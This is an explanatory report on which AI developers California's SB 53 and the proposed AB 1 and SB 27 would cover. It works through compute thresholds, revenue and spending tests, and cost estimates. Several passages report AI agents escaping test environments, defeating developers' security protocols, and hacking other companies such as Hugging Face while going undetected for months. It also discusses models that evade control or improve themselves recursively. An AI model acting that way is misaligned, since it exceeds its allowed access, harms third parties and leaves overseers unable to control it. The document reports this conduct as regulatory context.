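# Which AI developers California's November 2026 safety recommendations would cover, and what compliance would require

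## The law California has now and the changes proposed in November 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. California's rules for AI companies matter well beyond the state because so many of those companies are there. According to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26*, California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies.

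On 18 November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" (the November report), which recommends making the law much stricter. On 7 December two legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27, bills that would enact much of that advice. Of these texts, only SB 53 is legally binding today.

### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts with the foundation model, which it defines as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition includes the language models behind chatbots but not a program that only analyzes X-rays.

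A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single arithmetic step. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

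A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to make it one. A company can therefore fall under the Act before it has a finished model. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if it belongs to a conglomerate with revenue above that threshold. An independent start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one, and is exempt from most of the heavier duties.

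The Legislature set the lines there to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to its findings, which also acknowledge that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. To keep the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer current, the Act requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It can only recommend changes. In July 2026, the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) warned businesses that the definitions would probably expand, and AB 1 would change them.

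### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the Act's duties depend on one term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth more than $1 billion damaged or lost. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing at least one of these things:

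- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature excluded risks that come from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks that come from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excluded harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

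The definition is narrower than it looks because a risk must meet every element of it. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company's servers, it would have evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, either of which meets the behavioral part of the test. But the risk would be catastrophic under the Act only if the foreseeable harm exceeded 50 casualties or $1 billion. Events roughly like this brought the law back into question in 2026.

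### What companies must do now

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the company's website, a way for people to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A system card or model card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a model that a company keeps for its own use needs no transparency report.

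Frontier developers must also report any critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents are mostly limited to events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. When such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

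The law's main requirement applies to large frontier developers, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The first three are the thresholds for deciding that a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow, and the review before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, response to incidents, internal governance, and protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The remaining subjects are the company's use of national, international and industry standards, how it updates the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

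The Act lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address each one. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the Act does not require it to hire any. A developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, however, violates the Act. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The Act does not forbid changes that weaken the framework.

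A large developer's transparency report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and other steps the company took to follow its framework. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

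Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. These summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The public will get an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027.

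The last set of duties protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from disclosing a danger, or retaliate afterwards. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would usually include a safety researcher but not a salesperson, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies to the salesperson. Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. In this part of the Act, the definition of catastrophic risk covers all foundation models, not only frontier models, so an employee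 can also report a danger from a smaller model.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the disclosure every month and brief officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom the employee has accused. If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

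The Attorney General enforces the transparency and reporting duties through civil penalties. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, describes a law that concentrates on transparency and risk management and creates no new liability for harm. On that reading, the Act does not give injured people a new way to sue. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch", which seems fair, since SB 53 neither requires official approval before a model is released nor lets the state order a company to turn one off.

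### From the SB 1047 veto to the September 2026 order

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He agreed with its goals but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. SB 53 grew out of the expert working group he convened after the veto. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for annual third-party audits, full shutdown capability and incident reports within 72 hours.

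Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. Its stated reasons include apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. The order also cites calls from people in the industry, including company leaders, for slower development and tighter regulation.

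The State of California's Government Operations Agency had until 16 November to send Newsom recommendations, which it was to develop with national experts and in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services. The subject was the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of amending the state's AI safety laws. Newsom put at least four possible amendments to the agency:

1. Requiring every large frontier developer to embed independent verification organizations on site, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. These are private bodies that assess AI for safety and that the state will recognize under SB 813, a law Newsom had signed earlier that month.
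2. Requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file, against standards that a verification organization considers adequate.
3. Requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organization checking on an ongoing basis that it works.
4. Widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported.

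LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. The questions about outside audits and the kill switch clearly resemble that bill. The order gave the agency a task and deadlines for putting SB 813 and AB 1405 (a law on AI auditors) into practice, but it did not change any developer's duties.

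### The November report

The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the experts. Jason Goldman was the first White House Chief Digital Officer and an early product leader at Google and Twitter. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and on designing legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich is a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier science and technology and was a senior advisor to the United States AI Safety Institute.

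The main proposals, as the Governor's release gives them, are these:

- baseline safety standards that the state sets and all AI companies must follow;
- independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment;
- broader reporting of safety incidents;
- verified containment protocols for shutting models down, with power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
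- transparency about the automation of AI research, and power for the state to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The agency's recommendations go further than Newsom's four questions. They address recursive self-improvement, which the September order did not mention. The order also considered letting verification organizations judge which standards were adequate, but the agency wants the state to set the baseline. Newsom had asked about a switch that developers would build, and the agency also wants the state to have the power to order its use. It is unclear how literally to take the phrase "all AI companies", since both the existing Act and the December bills cover far fewer companies.

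The November report contains an agency's recommendations to the governor for amending statutes, which would take effect only if the Legislature passed a bill. The report itself doesn't bind any company, but developers covered by SB 53 must still comply with that law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation after he succeeds Newsom in January. Newsom called on Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum standard.

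### AB 1 and SB 27

Both bills date from 7 December 2026, the first day of the 2027–28 legislative session. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are the organizations or officials who formally back it, often after helping to draft it.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is the author of AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Its co-sponsors are two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, together with Attorney General Rob Bonta and the California Department of Justice. The bill would rewrite SB 53 from within, keeping its structure and adding to it. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the additions include:

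- compulsory assessments of catastrophic risk before a developer uses a frontier model internally or releases it;
- evaluators whom the state would assign to work inside large frontier developers;
- wider and faster incident reporting;
- emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services;
- stronger whistleblower protection.

The argument for AB 1 is that the present law is too narrow. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report to the state, including the best-known one, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, written for the privacy association IAPP, that Bonta has sued OpenAI over the attack. Bonta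 alleges that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing.

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists its sponsors as Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, the same coalition as for AB 1. Large frontier developers would have to publish monthly, independently verifiable reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would cap the computing power used to build more capable systems. The Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits, or delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

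AB 1 covers the November report's proposals on standards, outside oversight, incidents and emergency powers, and SB 27 covers the cap on recursive self-improvement. AB 1 would also add recursive self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks. *RTFB*, a close reading of both bills by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that they implement the report's recommendations and in some places go further. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but their contents support this conclusion. For example, the report recommends that the state have power to cap self-improvement, and SB 27 would set up the monthly accounting needed to make such a cap work and put a named office in charge of it.

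These two bills are easy to confuse with others from the same day. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reported more than a dozen AI bills. Mowshowitz mentions SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium, and SB 13, which appears to build on AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27 would limit and slow work on self-improving AI without banning it.

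The session's main work begins on 4 January 2027, and the wording of both bills may well change before any vote. Mowshowitz says AB 1 has technical issues but endorses it on the assumption that its authors will fix them.

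## Which developers would be covered

Whether SB 53 covers a company depends on what it has built, how much computing power it used, its revenue, and its connection to California. AB 1 would lower the computing threshold and would apparently measure a company's size by its AI spending instead of its revenue. The November report's effect on coverage is harder to determine because the Governor's office describes part of it as applying to "all AI developers".

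*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, starting with which companies the law covers. According to the report, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Companies that the law doesn't cover don't have to provide that evidence.

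### What the company has built

This step excludes most AI businesses. SB 53 covers only general-purpose foundation models, so it doesn't apply to a bank's fraud detector or a chess program, however much computing power was used to build it. The company must also have trained the model itself, or begun to, so a law firm that only pays for access to a chatbot isn't covered. Companies that modify or host another developer's model raise separate questions.

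Some models are hard to classify. A very large model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, which is one of the dangers the Act names. But its developer could argue that genetic data is not a "broad data set" and that the model's output is not general.

Bauer-Kahan's office describes AB 1 as applying to companies that train the most advanced models, and it keeps SB 53's term for them, "frontier developers". The bill would not cover narrow AI products.

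### How much computing power the training took

SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations. AB 1 would lower it to 10^25, a tenth as much, according to Mowshowitz. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

A developer can estimate its total before training starts. For language models, the usual approximation is:

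C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

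Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is about a third of SB 53's threshold and more than three times AB 1's. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens is over both:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 operations

A model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to whether the law covers it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and for these N should count only the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

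The other problem is that the formula, applied to the original training text, leaves out later training, while SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores, so the developer uses computation to generate text as well as to train on it. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would cross SB 53's threshold if later training took another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice as much as the original run. This developer, which AB 1 would cover from the start, could release the model while outside SB 53 and become a frontier developer under that law months later by improving the model.

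### What the company earns or spends

SB 53 classifies companies as frontier developers based on computing power, and as large frontier developers if they also meet a revenue test. That test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large in January 2027.

AB 1 would also have two tiers. Bauer-Kahan's office defines large frontier developers under the bill as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, and mentions no revenue test. If the spending test replaces the revenue test, some companies would move up a tier and a few might move down. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products would become a large developer. A company with $2 billion in revenue that had trained one frontier model and then nearly stopped its AI research could lose that status.

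SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, focused on models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. AB 1 uses the same figure for a year's spending on research and development, which would normally include salaries and experiments as well as the final training run, so a company could reach it with a much cheaper model.

A rough calculation gives a sense of who would be left in AB 1's lower tier. Suppose a company rents chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and cost $2 an hour, which are round figures for Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use in 2024 and 2025. Computing power for training would then cost:

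| Training run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (AB 1's threshold) | $14 million |
| 3.6 × 10^25 operations (the smaller example) | $50 million |
| 10^26 operations (SB 53's threshold) | $140 million |
| 1.8 × 10^26 operations (the larger example) | $250 million |

At these prices, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. Almost any company that trained a model above SB 53's current threshold within a single year would therefore count as large under AB 1, regardless of its revenue. The lower tier would consist mainly of companies whose models used more than 10^25 operations but cost too little to train to make the company large. The upper limit for these models would be somewhat below 7 × 10^25 operations, because staff and failed experiments use up part of the $100 million. Newer chips probably do the same work for less money, which would leave more companies in the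 lower tier.

### What connects the company to California

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* that nothing in SB 53 explicitly limits it to developers based in California. A company in Seattle or Paris therefore can't assume that its address exempts it. Many leading developers are based in California anyway, as Baker McKenzie (2025) noted when Newsom signed the law.

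For the others, the limits come mostly from outside the Act. American courts can generally hear a state's case against a company only if the company has some link to that state. An office, employees or paying customers in California would usually be enough. The hardest case for the state would be a foreign laboratory that posts a model online for anyone to download and has no staff, customers or assets in California. Even if the Attorney General won, collecting a penalty abroad would be difficult.

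AB 1 would probably not change this. Bauer-Kahan's office defines the companies the bill would cover by what they train and what they spend, and does not mention location.

### Four developers compared

Suppose four companies train one model each. Two train the smaller model from the example, and two train the larger. In each pair, one company has revenue of $200 million and the other has revenue of $2 billion. None has trained anything bigger.

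| Model and revenue | Under SB 53 now | Under AB 1, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 operations, $200 million | Not covered | Frontier developer; large if it spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| 3.6 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion | Not covered | The same |
| 1.8 × 10^26 operations, $200 million | Frontier developer | Almost certainly a large frontier developer in the year it trains the model |
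| 1.8 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion | Large frontier developer | The same |

The two companies with the smaller model have no duties under SB 53 today. Revenue of $2 billion does not change this, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the computing threshold.

The company with the larger model and $200 million in revenue must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents to the state, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and comply with whistleblower protections. Its competitor with $2 billion in revenue has the same duties and must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments in its transparency report, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and run an anonymous reporting channel for employees.

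Under AB 1, all four would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would apparently also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, since Bauer-Kahan's office describes that duty as applying to developers in general. Only the large ones would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. Because AB 1 keeps SB 53's structure, the duty to publish a framework would presumably also depend on the new definition of "large."

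The third company, which has $200 million in revenue and light duties today, would therefore see the biggest change, moving directly into the top tier. If it trains the model with borrowed or invested money, as a company of that size would probably have to, it would have the same duties to the state as a competitor with ten times its revenue. SB 27's monthly reports and limits on computing power are also aimed at large frontier developers.

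### Whether the November report means all AI developers

The Governor of California's release on the November report lists "Baseline standards for all AI developers" among its new elements, and states that the standards are ones "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would include the maker of a program that sorts job applications. Newsom's September order had asked about a much smaller group. The release is also more specific about the other proposals than about the standards:

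| Proposal | September order | Governor's description of the November report | December bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards | Documents that SB 53 already requires | "All AI companies" | AB 1: frontier developers, with the strongest duties for large ones |
| Outside oversight | Large frontier developers, for on-site verification | "Powerful AI models" | AB 1: large frontier developers |
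| Shutdown | Frontier models | "Dangerous systems" | AB 1: frontier developers |
| Limits on self-improvement | Not raised | AI that can develop more powerful versions of itself | SB 27: large frontier developers |

Only the baseline standards come with the word "all". There are at least three ways to understand it.

The broadest reading is that every company that makes AI would have to meet state safety standards. The wording supports this, and a report to the governor can recommend more than any bill would enact. But such a rule would cover thousands of businesses whose products could not plausibly kill 50 people, and it would be surprising if Newsom endorsed it. According to Baker McKenzie, he vetoed the 2024 bill partly because he considered it too broad and not tailored to actual risks shown by evidence.

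"All" could also mean that the companies already covered should all follow the same rules. The sentence in the release begins by contrasting standards set by the state with standards set by the companies themselves. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework, so two companies can follow quite different rules.

The third possibility is that the standards would apply to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework today, so this would explain why the Governor's office labeled the item "new". It also fits AB 1, which seems to require developers in both tiers to assess catastrophic risk before using or releasing a model.

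The third reading, perhaps combined with the second, seems the most likely. The release presents the recommendations as strengthening the state's existing AI safety framework, and the order had asked the agency about amending the state's AI safety laws. Mowshowitz, who thinks AB 1 and SB 27 implement the report, writes that both bills meaningfully restrict only frontier labs. A company that makes hospital scheduling software has no new duties under SB 53 and would have none under either bill. The Legislature would have to amend one of these bills or write a different one to cover such companies.

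### Arguments for and against each threshold

The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can apply it before training a model. A developer has to plan and pay for computing power in advance, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A test based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but a company might not learn that the law covered it until it had built the dangerous model.

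A computing threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger because it can cover harmless systems and miss risky smaller ones. Covering a harmless frontier model is less serious than it sounds, because SB 53 requires its developer to do some paperwork but does not stop the developer from releasing it.

The bigger problem is that a fixed computing threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was competitive with leading American models of the time. DeepSeek reported that the model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of AB 1's threshold and a thirtieth of SB 53's. If developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models.

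This is a reason to lower the threshold, as AB 1 would. But computing power is also getting cheaper, so over time more organizations can afford to exceed any fixed threshold. If a run of 10^25 operations costs around $14 million, a modest start-up could afford one, and it may have no employee responsible for reporting incidents within 24 hours. AB 1 addresses this by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that spend much more. Whether that is enough depends on how much work the duties for all frontier developers turn out to be, especially the risk assessments.

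Revenue is a bad measure of risk, although it is easy to check from the accounts companies already keep and is a reasonable measure of whether they can afford to comply. In its SB 53 findings, the California Legislature calls for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and having few customers does not make a developer's model safer. A revenue test is weakest for companies that raise large sums to do research and postpone selling anything.

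A spending test fixes much of that problem, since a company that spends $100 million a year on frontier research has money and does the work the law is concerned with. But the test is harder to apply, because a company such as Google uses the same chips and engineers for many purposes, and someone has to decide how much of their cost counts as frontier AI research. A company close to the threshold would have a reason to classify its research spending as something else. Outsiders usually can't see these figures, whereas many companies publish their revenue.

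Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that established companies welcome because they keep competitors out. He replies that the restrictions would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because they would bear a burden that smaller companies mostly would not. This is convincing for companies below 10^25 operations, but less so for a start-up like the third one in the example, which would face the same rules as Google under AB 1 with far less money to comply with them.

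Ziosi and colleagues argue that SB 53 exists to generate evidence. Their argument supports a wide lower tier with light duties. The state would learn of incidents at more companies, including some whose models are approaching the frontier, without having to send evaluators to all of them. Under the present threshold, it might never learn of those incidents.

### Which companies are above each threshold

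SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, and the companies behind the best-known closed models generally don't disclose the number of parameters or training tokens. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the computing power, and the state must consider this difficulty in its annual review of the definitions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest cases, because Mowshowitz names them as the companies that the bills would restrict. There is further evidence for OpenAI. Bauer-Kahan's office questions whether the attack on Hugging Face was serious enough to be reportable under SB 53, and that question matters only if OpenAI is a frontier developer.

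Anyone can do this calculation for a model whose developer publishes the figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold and well above AB 1's. SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If AB 1 keeps that wording, Llama 3.1 405B would make Meta a frontier developer on the day the bill took effect, even if Meta had trained nothing since. Meta may already be covered because of later models.

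DeepSeek-V3 would not bring DeepSeek under either law. The company's newer models could, because AB 1's threshold is only three times what V3 needed.

These examples suggest that AB 1 would mostly add companies just behind the leading developers. These would include developers that trained models on the scale of 2024's largest open releases, and new entrants that have reached that scale since. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also reported that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies.

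### Open-weight models

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. Publishing the weights counts as deployment because it makes the model available to third parties, so a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases them.

Some duties are hard to apply to open-weight models. A company that has released a model's weights often can't monitor how people use it, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers, and may learn of an incident from the news, if at all. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so the law does not penalize a developer for failing to report something it doesn't know about. AB 1's shorter deadlines would leave less time to find out what happened on someone else's computers.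 A shutdown order would be even harder to carry out, because the developer can't switch off copies that other people hold.

The lower threshold would also affect open-weight developers most directly, because the state or a competitor could easily use their published figures to show that they have crossed it.

### Models used only inside a company

SB 53 can apply to a developer that keeps its model private, because a developer becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run, before it has a model to release. If it also qualifies as a large developer, its framework and its regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services must cover the risks of internal use.

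Smaller frontier developers have no such duty. If a laboratory with little revenue trains a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. It also doesn't need to have a framework or send the state risk summaries. It must report critical safety incidents and may not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the state may never learn that the model exists if there are no incidents to report.

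The November report's proposals would close much of this gap if they apply to such a laboratory. According to the Governor of California, companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training and development as well as deployment. AB 1 would close the gap by requiring the laboratory to assess the model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and by having the state assign evaluators to large developers. The laboratory would count as large even if it never released a product, because the training run alone would probably cost more than $100 million.

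## What would reach cloud providers, customers and other business partners

Among private companies, SB 53 places duties only on frontier developers. Businesses that rent them chips, start-ups that adapt their models and hospitals that buy the finished products have no duties under it. AB 1 and SB 27 also target developers.

These partners may still be affected through their contracts. A developer often needs a partner's help to do what the state requires, and can make that help a condition of doing business. Lawyers call such terms flow-down obligations. Burgher Gray's *California AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, tells smaller developers to expect these obligations from partners, vendors or clients that the law covers.

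If a cloud company breaks a promise to help a developer investigate an incident, the developer can sue or end the contract. The Attorney General can enforce SB 53 against the developer but not against the cloud company.

### Cloud and data-center operators

California came close to regulating data centers directly in 2024. According to Baker McKenzie's summary of SB 1047 while it was pending, the bill would have required anyone operating a large enough computing cluster to investigate prospective customers and keep records of those checks for seven years. Operators would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that customers were using to train or run models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists these "know-your-customer" rules among the features of the bill that drew criticism. Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 has no equivalent rules. Baker McKenzie's later guide to SB 53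 describes duties for developers only.

The November report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. According to the Governor of California, companies would have to develop protocols for shutting down "their models", which suggests that this duty would fall on developers rather than cloud providers. It is less clear who would receive the state's order. If a developer could not or would not comply, the obvious next step would be to order the operator of the servers to shut the model down, so a later bill might well include cloud companies.

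Cloud companies should expect new contract terms even without a legal duty. A developer that rents chips can usually stop its own programs, but it may have less control when a cloud company sells access to the model through the cloud company's platform. The developer would then need the cloud company to agree to cut off access on request.

Security is another likely subject, because a large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from both outsiders and insiders, and those weights may sit on rented servers. Under SB 27, developers would also need records, because they would have to account every month for how they used their computing power, including any they rent.

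A cloud company does not become a frontier developer by renting out chips for someone else's training run. SB 53 defines a developer as the person who trains the model, which most naturally means the customer who designs and directs the run. Some cloud companies also train their own frontier models. Google, for example, would have duties for its Gemini models but not for a model a customer trained on Google's chips.

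The Legislature has put duties on hosts in a different law, the California AI Transparency Act, which deals with identifying AI-generated content. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a 2025 amendment extended that act to large online platforms, platforms that host generative AI, and makers of capture devices such as cameras. In September 2026 another amendment, SB 1000, removed a threshold of one million users, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A cloud company or a small software business may therefore have duties under the AI Transparency Act but none under SB 53.

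### Companies that fine-tune or build on a model

Many companies make AI products by sending requests to another company's model and building software around the answers. SB 53 doesn't treat these companies as developers, because they haven't trained a model.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it is a form of training. Suppose a company takes the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and trains it further on a billion tokens of hospital records. By the same formula, this takes:

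6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

That is about 1/40,000 of SB 53's threshold, and it would cost around $3,300 at the chip prices used earlier. Fine-tuning a much larger model would cost more, but the total would still be tiny by the Act's standards.

Under SB 53, the computing power that determines whether a model is a frontier model includes both the original training run and any later modifications. If the original developer used 1.8 × 10^26 operations, the fine-tuned version is a frontier model too, however little the second company added. Whether the second company is a frontier *developer* depends on whether the original developer's computing power counts toward its total.

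The better reading is that a company has to use that much computing power itself to count as a frontier developer. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that spent $3,300 on fine-tuning did not use the computing power that went into the original model.

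One could argue for counting both companies' work together, because the definition of a developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. The Act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. But a small software business could then become a frontier developer by spending a few hours modifying another company's model, which would be a strange result for a law meant to spare smaller companies. Baker McKenzie repeats the rule that later modifications count toward the total, but doesn't address modifications made by a different company.

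These are the results for three companies that adapt someone else's model:

| Original training | Adapter's training | Is the adapted model a frontier model? | Is the adapter a frontier developer, counting only its own computing power? | Counting both companies' computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^21 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

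The middle row shows a weakness in the better reading. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the adapted model is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. Nobody would therefore have to publish a transparency report for the model. Two companies under common ownership could divide the work this way on purpose, since SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for their computing power. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a deliberate split, and might apply the instruction to interpret the Act liberally.

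The question would matter more under AB 1's lower threshold, which a company adapting another developer's model could reach with about $14 million of its own training at the earlier prices. A well-funded start-up could plausibly spend that much on reinforcement learning to improve an open-weight model. If AB 1 kept SB 53's wording and a court counted both companies' training, everyone who fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would become a frontier developer.

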